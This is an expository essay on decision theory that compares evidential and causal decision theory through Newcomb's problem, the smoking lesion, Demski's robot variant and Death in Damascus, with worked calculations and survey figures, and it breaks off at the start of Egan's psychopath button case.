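# Newcomb's Problem, the Smoking Lesion and Related Tests of Decision Theories, for Ideal and for Bounded Agents

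## What is Newcomb's problem, and how do the theories answer it?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. The usual rule is to take the act with the best expected outcome. This is normally clear enough, because an act is evidence of a good outcome when it helps cause that outcome, as when someone expects to stay dry because their umbrella keeps the rain off. The rule is ambiguous in Newcomb's problem, where one of the available acts is strong evidence that a box contains a large sum of money but does nothing to put the money there. Philosophers have disagreed for more than fifty years about whether such evidence should guide the choice. Defenders of evidential decision theory (EDT) think an agent should choose the act conditional on which the expected outcome is best, while defenders of causal decision theory (CDT) think it should choose the act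 whose causal effects have the best expected outcome.

The physicist William Newcomb thought of the puzzle in 1960. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), it reached the philosopher Robert Nozick at a cocktail party through a mutual friend, the Princeton mathematician David Kruskal. Nozick first discussed it in print in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969) and returned to it in 1974 and 1993, according to Schmidtz and Wright's *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008). The 1974 piece responded to the many letters that readers sent after Martin Gardner presented the puzzle in his July 1973 *Scientific American* column. Gardner published Nozick's response in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*.

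### The two boxes

An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Some time earlier, a predictor examined the agent and forecast its choice. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The predictor has a long record of being right. The agent knows all of this and wants only to get as much money as possible.

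| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) lists details that matter but that most statements of the problem leave unstated. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. The agent has ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, since earlier thinking might have influenced the forecast. The accuracy R, the probability that the forecast is right given the act chosen, is the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. The agent has no private knowledge about itself, including how its deliberation is going, that gives it reason to think its own chance of being predicted correctly is above or below R. Nozick's 1974 statement adds that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it foresees that the agent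 will let a random event decide.

The argument for taking only the opaque box is that people who do so almost certainly get $1,000,000, while people who take both boxes almost certainly get only $1,000. The argument for taking both is that the million is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and either way the two boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. Both arguments look sound, and Nozick thought the real task was to explain what is wrong with one of them.

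### Expected utility, dominance and the exam

Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. For convenience, one dollar is one unit of utility here. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability of the state of the world that would produce it. Dominance is a shortcut that needs no probabilities. If the acts do not affect which state the world is in, and one act is better than another in every state, the agent should choose the better act.

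That last qualification matters a great deal, as an exercise in the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* shows. A student is deciding whether to study for an exam. Passing is worth 5 to her if she hasn't studied and 1 if she has, because studying is no fun. Failing is worth −2 if she hasn't studied and −8 if she has. Whether she passes or fails, she is better off not having studied, so she concludes that she need not study.

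Her mistake is to ignore that studying raises her chance of passing, say from 20% to 90%. With these probabilities as weights, studying comes to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1 and not studying to 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study. Everyone agrees that she reasoned badly, and the dispute over Newcomb's problem is largely about why. Two diagnoses fit the exam equally well. One is that passing and failing are not *probabilistically* independent of whether she studies, because the probability of passing changes when one supposes that she studies. The other is that they are not *causally* independent of it, because studying helps cause her to pass.

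EDT rests on probability alone. The conditional probability of a state S given an act A, written P(S | A), is the probability that both hold divided by the probability of A. EDT uses these as its weights:

Evidential expected utility of A = Σ P(S | A) × u(A and S)

The sum runs over any set of states of which exactly one must be true. CDT restricts the sum to states K that the act cannot influence, and weights each by its plain probability:

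Causal expected utility of A = Σ P(K) × u(A and K)

David Lewis, who helped develop CDT, insisted that the weights in this formula must be unconditional. Neal quotes him on this because replacing them with P(K | A) would turn the formula back into EDT.

EDT is simpler than CDT. It needs no notion of cause, which philosophers have found very hard to define, and its answer, unlike CDT's, does not depend on how one divides up the states. Nozick's 1974 piece illustrates this dependence with a second payoff table, whose columns are "forecast right" and "forecast wrong". In this table, one-boxing pays $1,000,000 or nothing and two-boxing pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, so neither act dominates. EDT gives the same result from either table. A causal theorist has to reject the second one because CDT needs states that the agent's choice cannot influence, and once the contents are in place, that choice determines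 whether the forecast was right.

### Conditioning and intervening

A causal graph, which has an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, makes the difference between the two formulas easier to see. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from the agent's state of mind at the examination to the forecast, and another runs from the forecast to the contents of the opaque box. The agent's state of mind also leads, through later deliberation, to the choice. No arrow runs from the choice to the contents.

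To condition on an act is to treat it as evidence. Learning that the agent takes one box is evidence about its state of mind, and so about the forecast and the money. To intervene on an act, in the sense that the computer scientist Judea Pearl made standard, is to remove every arrow that leads into the choice, set the choice directly, and leave the rest of the graph unchanged. Pearl writes the resulting probability that the box is full as P(full | do(one-box)). Because the arrow into the choice is gone, the choice is no longer evidence about anything upstream of it.

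Suppose that R is 0.9 and that the agent, before deciding, thinks itself as likely to take one box as two. The probability that the opaque box is full is then 0.5. EDT conditions on the agent's choice, which makes the probability 0.9 if the agent takes one box and 0.1 if it takes two. CDT, in a case this simple, amounts to intervening on the choice, which leaves the probability at 0.5 either way.

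The economist William Bamberger, one of Gardner's correspondents, had made much the same complaint against one-boxers without using the graph. He thought they compare the average winnings of two groups of people, when they should compare what the same person would get from each of two acts.

### The verdicts in numbers

At R = 0.9 the evidential sums are:

One box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

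Two boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

EDT's answer is one box, by a wide margin. How accurate must the predictor be for that? Write M for the large prize and k for the small one. One-boxing is worth R × M. Two-boxing is worth (1 − R) × (M + k) + R × k, which simplifies to (1 − R) × M + k. The first exceeds the second when (2R − 1) × M > k, that is, when

R > 1/2 + k / (2M)

With k = $1,000 and M = $1,000,000, the threshold is 0.5005, so a predictor barely better than a coin toss is enough. Many of the readers who wrote to Gardner had calculated the same figure and saw no further difficulty. The threshold is this low only because the prizes are so unequal. If the opaque box could hold no more than $2,000, the predictor would have to be right more than 75% of the time. The 0.5005 figure also depends on each extra dollar being worth as much as the last. The political scientist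 William Riker suggested in a letter that one-boxers and two-boxers merely value money differently, but Nozick answered that two people may make the same choices among ordinary gambles and still choose differently in Newcomb's problem.

For CDT, let q be the agent's probability that the opaque box is full. One-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000, which equals q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more for every q, which restates the dominance argument in terms of probabilities. R may affect q, but the difference doesn't depend on q, so no degree of accuracy can reverse the answer as long as the choice has no influence on the contents.

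| Accuracy R | EDT: one box | EDT: two boxes | CDT: gain from taking both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 | $1,000 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $101,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 | $1,000 |

An agent that is sure it will follow CDT, and knows that R is 0.9, puts q at 0.1 and expects $101,000, the same sum that EDT assigns to two-boxing. The theories disagree about what the agent would have had if it had taken one box. The evidential calculation gives $900,000, while the causal one gives $100,000, since the box would have been just as likely to be empty. The dispute is over which of these two figures should guide the decision, and arithmetic cannot settle it.

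*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes an imaginary friend whom causal theorists use to try to settle the problem. The friend helped to fill the boxes, knows what is in them, and has agreed to signal which choice would pay better. She will signal "both" whether the opaque box is empty or full, so an agent that trusts her can act on her advice without looking at the signal. EDT leads to an odd attitude to information. An agent that follows it would take both boxes once it knew the contents, whatever they were. Because taking both is evidence that the million is missing, the agent would gladly pay the predictor £500 (the chapter counts in pounds) to keep the contents secret.

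An evidential theorist can answer that the friend's advice depends on the assumption that the contents should be held fixed while one compares the acts, which is the assumption in dispute. Still, the assumption is not arbitrary, since people rely on it in almost every other decision they make by considering consequences.

### What a test case can prove

A problem is Newcomb-like when an act correlates with a relevant fact that it does not cause, whether or not there is a predictor. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two partners in crime must each confess or stay silent. A prisoner who confesses gets five years if the partner also confesses and goes free if the partner stays silent. A prisoner who stays silent gets eight years if the partner confesses and one year if the partner also stays silent. Confessing dominates, so a prisoner who follows CDT confesses. But suppose the partners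 think so much alike that each is 80% confident they will choose the same way. If each year in prison counts as −1, confessing has an evidential value of −4 and staying silent has a value of −2.4, so a prisoner who follows EDT stays silent.

However, EDT and CDT disagree only when the correlation is strong enough. At 60% confidence EDT also favours confessing, just as it favours two boxes when R is 0.5003. A case on which the theories agree cannot help anyone choose between them, so Neal counts a case as a genuine Newcomb problem only if EDT and CDT conflict. He notes that the philosophers Arif Ahmed and José Luis Bermúdez also require this.

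When the theories conflict, at least one of them is wrong about the case, but the conflict alone doesn't show which. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, illustrate this with a joke theory, "alphabetical decision theory", whose followers always pick the act that comes first in the alphabet. A predictor could reward exactly those people and punish everybody else, so they would do very well in that one situation. Their success would be no reason to adopt the theory, because it gives bad answers nearly everywhere else. That gives us grounds for attributing the other theories' poor results to the situation rather than to the theories themselves.

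Two-boxers often say that Newcomb's problem, too, simply rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that, without further argument, this begs the question, because it assumes that one-boxing is irrational. They are right, but one-boxers also beg the question if they reject CDT just because it recommends taking both boxes. A theory's verdict counts against it only if there is some independent reason to think the verdict is wrong.

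Nozick looked for such a reason in a case where he thought nobody would hesitate. A man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a gene that kills people in their mid-thirties and also inclines them to scholarship; the other did not. The son would slightly prefer being an academic to being a baseball player, but choosing academia would be evidence that he has the gene, so he chooses baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". The son's choice is evidence about who his father was but cannot change who he was, and Nozick inferred that a merely probabilistic link between acts and states is not enough to reject dominance reasoning. The smoking lesion, the best-known case with this structure, has since become the standard objection to EDT.

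But he warned that one cannot decide a hard case just by finding an easy one that resembles it, since whatever makes one hard and the other easy may also be a reason to decide them differently. Anyone who offers such a parallel must explain why the hard case is less clear, and the explanation must not give a reason for a different verdict. He asked the same of readers who had called Newcomb's problem equivalent to a game in which the agent moves first and openly.

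### How opinion divides

In the first 148 letters to *Scientific American*, 89 readers favoured taking one box and 37 favoured taking both. Another 13 thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, five proposed ways to cheat, and four argued that the predictor's existence leads to a contradiction.

Professional philosophers, by contrast, lean toward taking two boxes. In 2009 PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, surveyed the faculty of 99 departments picked largely by ranking. Its *Preliminary Survey results* show that 292 of 931 respondents (31.4%) favored two boxes, 198 (21.3%) favored one, and 441 (47.4%) were counted under "other". PhilPapers surveyed a wider population in 2020. Its *Survey Results* for that year show 39.0% of 1,071 respondents accepting or leaning toward two boxes, 31.2% toward one, and 30.8% under "other". Another 714 skipped the question or did not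 know the problem well enough to answer.

These figures are not good evidence that both camps grew, because the populations differ and the 2009 count of "other" included people who skipped the question, whom the 2020 percentages leave out. PhilPapers publishes separate comparisons of matched departments for measuring trends. The balance between the two camps within each year is safe to compare. Of those who took a side, about 60% were two-boxers in 2009 and about 56% in 2020. The split was much wider among the 48 decision theorists who answered in 2020, of whom 73% chose two boxes and 21% chose one. This is weak evidence about who is right, since the group is small and its members may have taken up the subject because they already favored causal reasoning.

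Someone who votes for one box may not favor EDT, because two more recent theories also lead to one-boxing. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent should follow the policy that looked best before it took any observation into account, where a policy is a rule that assigns an act to each possible observation. Under functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares defend, an agent should choose as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or models that procedure, including when the predictor does so.

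## Does evidential decision theory forbid smoking in the smoking lesion?

The smoking lesion became the standard objection to EDT because, unlike in Newcomb's problem, nearly everyone agrees about what to do. Its premise was once a serious scientific hypothesis. When researchers in the 1950s found that lung cancer was far more common among smokers, the statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that the same genes might dispose people both to smoke and to develop cancer. Tobacco companies promoted this kind of explanation because, according to *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, they assumed that people who believed it would keep smoking. Smoking does cause lung cancer, but the thought experiment is set in a world where Fisher's hypothesis is true.

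In that world a lesion (a gene, in some versions) makes people likely to smoke and, separately, likely to develop cancer. Smoking itself is harmless. The agent knows this, enjoys smoking, and cares much more about avoiding cancer. She cannot tell whether she has the lesion and cannot do anything about it. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the case to the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who published it in 1980. Most people think she should smoke, because abstaining would deprive her of some pleasure and do nothing for her health.

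### A worked example

Suppose half the population has the lesion, including 80% of those who smoke and 20% of those who abstain. Cancer develops in 80% of people with the lesion and 10% of people without it, whether or not they smoke. Cancer is worth −100 to the agent and smoking is worth +10. EDT uses the probability of cancer given each act:

P(cancer | smoke) = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.66

P(cancer | abstain) = 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24

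The expected utility is therefore 10 − 66 = −56 for smoking and −24 for abstaining, so an agent who follows EDT abstains. CDT uses the unconditional probability of cancer, 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45, for both acts. This gives −35 for smoking and −45 for abstaining, so an agent who follows CDT smokes.

EDT and CDT disagree about smoking only if the correlation between smoking and the lesion is strong enough. The relevant measure is g, the probability of the lesion given smoking minus its probability given abstaining. The lesion raises the chance of cancer by 0.7, which lowers expected utility by 70, so the evidential value of smoking exceeds that of abstaining by 10 − 70g. EDT therefore forbids smoking only if g is greater than 1/7, or about 0.14. In the example g is 0.6. EDT will agree with CDT if the agent learns something that brings her own g below 1/7.

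### The tickle defence

Defenders of EDT reply that the 80% and 20% describe a population, and the agent knows more about herself than that she belongs to it. A lesion would most plausibly make people smoke by giving them a craving, and the agent can notice whether she has one. Once she knows, smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion. The craving screens off the act from the lesion, so P(lesion | craving, smoke) = P(lesion | craving). Philosophers call this the tickle defence, after a distinctive sensation that reveals the underlying condition.

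Suppose, in the same example, that 90% of people with the craving and 10% of people without the craving have the lesion. The original population figures still hold if seven in eight smokers and one in eight abstainers have the craving.

| What the agent notices | P(cancer) | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A craving | 0.73 | −63 | −73 |
| No craving | 0.17 | −7 | −17 |

As long as smoking is worth 10 to her in both cases, EDT now favours smoking in both, by the same margin as CDT. An agent with the craving already got the bad news when she noticed it, and abstaining will not change that news.

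Not every motive comes with a feeling, so the philosopher Ellery Eells generalized the argument. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) sets out his version in detail. Eells assumed that a common cause can lead a rational agent to act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act look best, and that she believes this. Knowledge of her own beliefs and desires (a "metatickle") then takes the place of the craving in the argument. Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT, emphasized timing. An agent acts on the beliefs and desires she has at the end of deliberation, and he thought that by then her choice provides no further evidence.

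Eells's first version also assumed that a common cause screens off its effects from each other. *Common Causes and Decision Theory* (Eells and Sober, online 2022) defends EDT without that assumption. In a different objection, *metatickles and ratificationism* argues that Eells's ideal deliberation would not always settle on the right act, even if it removed every misleading correlation. But that objection concerns problems in which the right act is not dominant, and smoking is dominant here.

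### Motives the agent cannot see

The defence assumes that the lesion works through a desire and that the agent knows whether she has that desire. Wolfgang Schwarz questions both assumptions in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a discussion of Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*.

Bas van Fraassen suggested a lesion that affects whether an intention to smoke leads to actual smoking. Someone's smoking could then be evidence of the lesion even if she had no unusual desire to smoke. Ahmed answers that such an agent really chooses only whether to *try* to smoke. Trying is no evidence of the lesion, so EDT permits her to try. Schwarz accepts this answer, and it seems right for any lesion that acts after the decision.

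A lesion that interferes with deliberation is harder to deal with. Suppose it makes people misjudge the reasons for and against smoking, so that they conclude in favour of it more often than they should. They have no craving to notice beforehand, and reaching the conclusion is itself evidence of the lesion. Eells's assumption rules this case out, because it requires the lesion to work through a rational evaluation of the acts. The case is still a poor objection to EDT. If the lesion has corrupted someone's reasoning, her choice no longer shows what EDT recommends, and if she is sure that her reasoning is sound, she has no reason to treat her conclusion as a symptom. The difficulty remains for an agent who suspects that her reasoning may be faulty and has to decide anyway. Huttegger likewise places the remaining conflicts between EDT and CDT in cases where a decision maker expects not to be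 fully effective as an agent.

Ahmed, citing Paul Horwich, suggests that nobody could apply the rules of decision theory without full information about her own beliefs and desires, which would rule out an agent who reasons well but does not know what she wants. Schwarz thinks this is confused. Decision theory requires an agent to choose the act that is best given the beliefs and desires she actually has. She may do that reliably without being able to report any of them, and many psychological theories hold that desires people don't know they have drive much of what they do.

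I think Schwarz is right about this, though partial self-knowledge may be enough. In the worked example, self-knowledge only has to bring g below 1/7. The threshold is much lower in Yudkowsky and Soares's version, where smoking is worth $1,000, survival is worth $1,000,000, and the lesion raises the chance of cancer from 1% to 99%. EDT then forbids smoking if g is above roughly 0.001, so an agent would need almost perfect insight into her motives for EDT to permit smoking.

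Ahmed also suggests that an agent who lacks this insight would gain it by deliberating, because as she decides to smoke she becomes confident that she will, and can infer the desire from that. Schwarz replies that the information comes too late. Until she is certain that she will smoke, smoking is still bad news. Once she is certain, she has made up her mind, and the evidential value of abstaining is undefined because abstaining has probability zero.

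Skyrms found a related difficulty by treating deliberation as a gradual process. In his model, as Huttegger describes it, the agent starts with some probability of choosing each act and shifts towards whichever act currently has the higher evidential value. As she becomes more certain of what she will do, she learns more about her own attitudes, and the correlation between act and state weakens. Skyrms applied the model to Newcomb's problem, but it carries over to the lesion. Let q be the agent's probability of smoking and suppose, for illustration, that g = 2.4 × q × (1 − q), which is 0.6 when she is undecided and zero when she is certain either way. An undecided agent drifts towards abstaining until q is about 0.06. At that point g is 1/7 and the two acts look equally good, so she gets stuck before reaching the certainty that would give her full self-knowledge. Only an agent who began more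 than about 94% sure of smoking would end up certain to smoke.

Huttegger drops an assumption that Skyrms shared with Eells and Jeffrey, and his resulting models of deliberation avoid this problem. He calls his proposal modest, claiming that EDT and CDT agree in more cases than philosophers had thought, but not in all.

Ahmed has one more argument, which requires less self-knowledge. Suppose EDT forbids smoking. Suppose also that the agent knows that smoking is worse news than abstaining, and that if she abstains, it will be for this reason. Abstaining is then evidence that she is inclined to follow EDT, which has nothing to do with the lesion. So smoking is not worse news, which contradicts the starting assumption.

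Schwarz answers with a more detailed case, "Smoking Lesion 2". The gene causes a desire to smoke so strong that carriers would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. People without the gene have at most a weak desire to smoke. The agent lacks the gene but doesn't know it; she slightly prefers smoking and strongly prefers to avoid cancer. If she abstains, she can be confident that she is not a carrier, because carriers always smoke. EDT therefore forbids her to smoke, while CDT permits it. Ahmed's argument doesn't apply, because she doesn't know whether she has a carrier's preferences, and so doesn't know whether smoking is bad news by her own preferences.

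Ahmed might call this case unrealistic. Schwarz disagrees, and adds that even an unrealistic case would be a problem for EDT if it were coherent and EDT gave clearly bad advice in it, though he is not fully convinced that his own case is coherent. He is right that the case need not be realistic. But the original smoking lesion persuades people because they can easily imagine being the smoker. It is much harder to imagine being someone who cannot tell whether she would accept cancer for the sake of a cigarette, so our intuitions about what she should do deserve less trust.

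### Robots that do not know their own preferences

Abram Demski's *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (2017) presents a case built around this kind of ignorance. A "steelman" is the strongest version of an argument. Demski considers the original problem ill-posed because it assumes that people with the lesion smoke more than others. If everyone follows EDT, nobody smokes, with or without the lesion, and the correlation disappears.

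His replacement case has two kinds of robot, in equal numbers. Smoke-lovers value smoking at +10. The others value it at −1, because of the expense. Both kinds value being destroyed at −100. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys them all, whether or not they smoke. Each robot uses its own preferences to calculate the value of its acts, but to rule out the tickle defence, the part of it that holds its beliefs has no access to those preferences or to the calculation.

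A smoke-lover that follows CDT puts its chance of destruction at 50% whether or not it smokes. It values smoking at 10 − 50 = −40 and abstaining at −50, so it smokes. For a smoke-lover that follows EDT, the answer depends on what the other robots do. Demski has every robot act at random a small fraction of the time, so that no act has probability zero. If smoke-lovers smoked no more often than other robots, smoking would not be evidence of being a smoke-lover, and they would want to smoke. If they all smoked, smoking would mean almost certain destruction, and they would want to abstain. The equilibrium lies in between. A reader of the post derived a formula which implies that, as the fraction of random acts shrinks towards zero, smoke-lovers smoke 1.5 times as often as other robots. A robot that smokes is then 60% likely to be a smoke-lover, so a smoke-lover values smoking at 10 − 60 = −50,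 the same as abstaining. Nearly all smoke-lovers therefore abstain, although the hunter destroys them whether or not they smoke.

This looks like a mistake by EDT, and Demski argues that choosing a policy in advance would not correct it, since the robots have no useful, more ignorant standpoint to choose from. But another reader showed that the same ignorance can make CDT do worse than EDT if the payoffs are changed. In this version, a smoke-lover gains 10 from smoking if the hunter is going to destroy it and loses 90 otherwise, while the other robots always lose 100 by smoking. Abstaining is worth 0 to every robot. A smoke-lover that follows CDT calculates the value of smoking as 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40 and abstains. One that follows EDT reasons that only a smoke-lover would smoke, so if it smokes, the hunter must be going to destroy it. It therefore smokes and gains 10. A third reader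 defended CDT's answer as correct given what the robot knows.

The same critic attributed the problem in Demski's case to an inconsistency in the robots' calculation. A smoke-lover considers the possibility that it is not a smoke-lover, yet values that possibility with a smoke-lover's preferences. A robot that is really unsure what it wants should instead value each possibility by the preferences it would have there. Smoking then comes to 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−1) = −45.5 and abstaining to −50 for every robot. They all smoke, so smoking is not evidence of anything, and EDT agrees with CDT. However, this fix makes even the robots that dislike smoking smoke. Demski concedes that his robots are badly designed and that his conclusion may depend on the details, so the case does not refute EDT. It does support a more general idea that he finds plausible, which is that EDT and CDT would agree for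 an agent that could condition on everything that feeds into its decision, and that CDT is a way to correct for what an agent cannot observe.

### Would the same defence take both boxes?

If self-knowledge lets an agent who follows EDT smoke, it may also make her take both boxes in Newcomb's Problem. If the predictor foresaw her choice from her beliefs and desires, and she knows what they are, her choice tells her nothing more about the opaque box, so EDT favours taking the extra $1,000. Eells and Jeffrey welcomed this result because they wanted EDT to respect causal intuitions. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the tickle defence, like Jeffrey's related demand that a choice be ratifiable (that it still look best once the agent is sure of making it), yields a version of EDT that recommends both smoking and two-boxing.

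An evidential theorist who wants to smoke and take one box therefore has to explain why introspection helps in one problem and not in the other. The difference comes partly from how the problems are set up. In Neal's statement of Newcomb's problem, the agent has no private knowledge that bears on her own chance of being predicted correctly, so noticing that she prefers one box or two doesn't change the correlation. The usual story of the lesion, however, allows for a noticeable craving. This still leaves the question of whether Neal's stipulation is reasonable.

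It is reasonable if the predictor tracks the whole course of the agent's reasoning. A craving exists before deliberation starts, but the agent can learn the outcome of her reasoning only by finishing it. Schwarz describes how to stage such a case with ordinary people. An experimenter tells a volunteer that she has just swallowed a pill that briefly blocks the formation of memories, and that yesterday she took the same pill and faced the same two boxes. The transparent box holds $10. The opaque box holds $1,000 if she took only that box yesterday, and nothing if she took both. Her winnings go to her favourite charity. She has watched the experimenter predict other people correctly, though they may have been paid actors. The volunteer faces a Newcomb problem as long as she believes the story, even if it is false, and Schwarz thinks many people would give it more than 80% credence. Here the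 "predictor" is an earlier run of the volunteer's own deliberation, and she can't work out how that deliberation comes out just from knowing that she likes money.

Ahmed is more sceptical about realistic cases. He rejects most of the proposed examples, including the medical ones, and accepts only versions of the prisoner's dilemma, where neither answer is obviously wrong. If he is right, EDT never gives clearly bad advice in situations people are likely to face.

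Yudkowsky and Soares instead distinguish the problems by whether something models the agent's decision. Newcomb's predictor does and the lesion does not, which is why FDT recommends taking one box and smoking. They support the distinction with a test. An agent who follows CDT will accept a binding commitment to take one box if she is offered it before the predictor makes its forecast. She will refuse a binding commitment never to smoke, offered before any cancer spreads, because it cannot improve her chance of survival. A commenter in *The Smoking Lesion*, an online discussion of the case, similarly argues that Newcomb's predictor responds to the disposition to two-box, while the disposition to smoke is harmless and merely shares a cause with cancer. The test does show a real difference in what an agent could have achieved earlier, but a two-boxer can grant this and deny that it matters once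 the boxes are filled.

### Scoring the theories on a population

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that philosophers often claim one theory outperforms another without defining performance. He proposes a definition and applies it to a structural equation model of the smoking lesion. Each variable in such a model is a function of its direct causes and an error term, which stands for everything else that affects it. An agent is one complete set of values for the error terms, and a population is a probability distribution over such sets. His model has variables for the lesion, smoking, cancer and utility, and also for the decision theory the agent follows and the agent's beliefs about the population.

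His measure is the average utility the population would have if a policy-maker could make everyone follow a given theory, perhaps through education. In the worked example, everyone would abstain under EDT, for an average of −45, and smoke under CDT, for an average of −35. The population following EDT would not average the −24 that EDT assigned to abstaining, because that figure reflects how rare the lesion is among people who abstain now, and persuading everyone else to abstain would not remove anyone's lesion.

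Measuring the theories by intervention does not favour CDT in this model. The lesion has no influence on which theory people follow, so those who already follow EDT also average −45. An evidential theorist could better object to how Sjölander defines EDT, since his evidential agents condition on their act and on nothing else about themselves. An agent who also took into account that she follows EDT would put her chance of having the lesion at 50% if she abstained, not 20%. The tickle defence appeals to this kind of self-knowledge.

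Sjölander also proposes personal decision theory, under which an agent chooses the act that she expects would give her, personally, the most utility. His versions of EDT and CDT use population averages instead. Suppose 70% of people would be better off smoking and 30% better off abstaining, with the better act worth 1 to each person and the worse act 0. Under CDT, as he defines it, everyone smokes and the average utility is 0.7, whereas under personal decision theory each person takes the act that is better for them and the average is 1.

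Sjölander proves that personal decision theory scores at least as well as any other theory, and that CDT scores at least as well as any theory that prescribes the same act to everyone, which here includes EDT. Both results assume that agents have correct beliefs about everything they must consider under their theory, and that the theory an agent follows affects her utility only through the act she chooses. For personal decision theory the first assumption is very demanding, because the agent must know exactly what would happen to her under each act, including whether she would get cancer, and with that knowledge she would hardly need a decision theory. The theory's advantage over CDT comes from this extra information, and a causal theorist who had it would choose the same way. Sjölander suspects that some authors have used "CDT" to mean something like personal decision theory, and he thinks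 it makes little sense to separate causal from evidential utility for a single, fully described agent.

The second assumption fails in Newcomb's problem if the predictor can detect which theory the agent follows, or signs of it such as eye movements or neural activity. Personal decision theory and CDT lead the agent to take both boxes, while EDT leads the agent to take one if the predictor is accurate enough. Sjölander assumes that two theories are equally easy to predict if they always prescribe the same act. CDT then scores better than EDT if following CDT instead of EDT would raise the probability of a two-boxing prediction by less than the small prize divided by the large one. With prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, the same measure that ranks CDT above EDT in the smoking lesion ranks EDT above CDT if the increase exceeds a tenth of a percentage point.

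## Which cases are hard for causal decision theory?

CDT always recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because doing so yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, whatever the agent believes about its contents. CDT has more trouble when no act dominates. An act can then be evidence about something the agent cannot influence, and that evidence can favour a different act. In such cases, as soon as she leans towards one option, CDT gives her reason to prefer another.

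### Death in Damascus

The classic example is *Death in Damascus*, which *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978) adapts from an old story. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for him the next day. He flees to Aleppo, where Death had already planned to meet him. Gibbard and Harper add that Death works from an appointment book, written weeks ahead from highly reliable predictions, and that a person dies only if the book lists the city they are in. The man knows all this. Going to Aleppo is strong evidence that the book lists Aleppo, and staying is strong evidence that it lists Damascus, but nothing he does now can change the entry.

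Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, work through a version with slightly uneven costs. Survival is worth $1,000, staying is free and travelling to Aleppo costs $1. They make Death a perfect predictor for simplicity, though little changes if he is only nearly perfect. Let p be the agent's credence (her degree of confidence, from 0 to 1) that she will stay. Since Death will be wherever she is, p is also her credence that he will be in Damascus. CDT holds that figure fixed while comparing the acts:

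Staying: (1 − p) × 1,000

Fleeing: p × 1,000 − 1

Suppose she starts out 90% confident that she will stay. Staying is then worth 100 and fleeing 899, so it seems she should flee. But she believes she follows CDT, so learning that fleeing looks better should make her more confident that she will flee, and therefore that Death is in Aleppo. If p falls to 0.6, staying is worth 400 and fleeing 599. If it falls to 0.3, staying is worth 700 and fleeing 299, which should make her more confident that she will stay. As long as she adjusts gradually and doesn't jump to certainty, she ends up where the two values are equal, at p = 0.5005, with a credence of 0.4995 that she will go to Aleppo.

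Fusco (2023) points out in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* that in Newcomb's problem too, an agent who becomes surer that she will two-box becomes more pessimistic about getting the million, but this never gives her a reason to switch to one-boxing.

### What the equilibrium tells her to do

The figure of 0.4995 is a credence about what she will do, and it is not obvious how she should act given that credence. Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce both build on Skyrms's model of deliberation but disagree about this. Arntzenius thinks that CDT ultimately determines only what the agent should believe, not which act is rational. Joyce thinks she may choose either act, or toss a coin of any bias to decide.

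Soares and Levinstein assume that she tosses a coin that matches her credences. Their reason is that someone who often faced such problems, and always ended up with a credence of 0.5005 in staying, would have badly calibrated beliefs if she in fact stayed 90% of the time. The coin is unpredictable to her but not to Death, so she dies every time, and a little under half the time she has also paid for the journey. (Coins that the predictor cannot foresee raise separate questions.)

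At the equilibrium, CDT assigns each act a value of 499.50, even though the agent is certain that she and Death will meet. This is what each act would be worth if Death's location were independent of her choice. She knows it is not, so the figure does not predict how she will do.

EDT gives a stable answer. Staying is worth 0 and fleeing −1, so the agent should stay and save the dollar. Soares and Levinstein agree with the verdict, although they think EDT reaches it for the wrong reason. The case is a rather mild objection to CDT, because the agent is doomed in either city and CDT can cost her at most $1. A defender of CDT can also reasonably say that she ought to feel torn.

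### The psychopath button and the murder lesion

That defence is less convincing when one of the options is safe. In a case that Andy Egan published in 2007, an agent can press a button that kills every psychopath. She wants to live in a world without psychopaths, but she wants even more to stay alive. She is fairly sure that she isn't a psychopath, but she is certain that only a psychopath would press the button.

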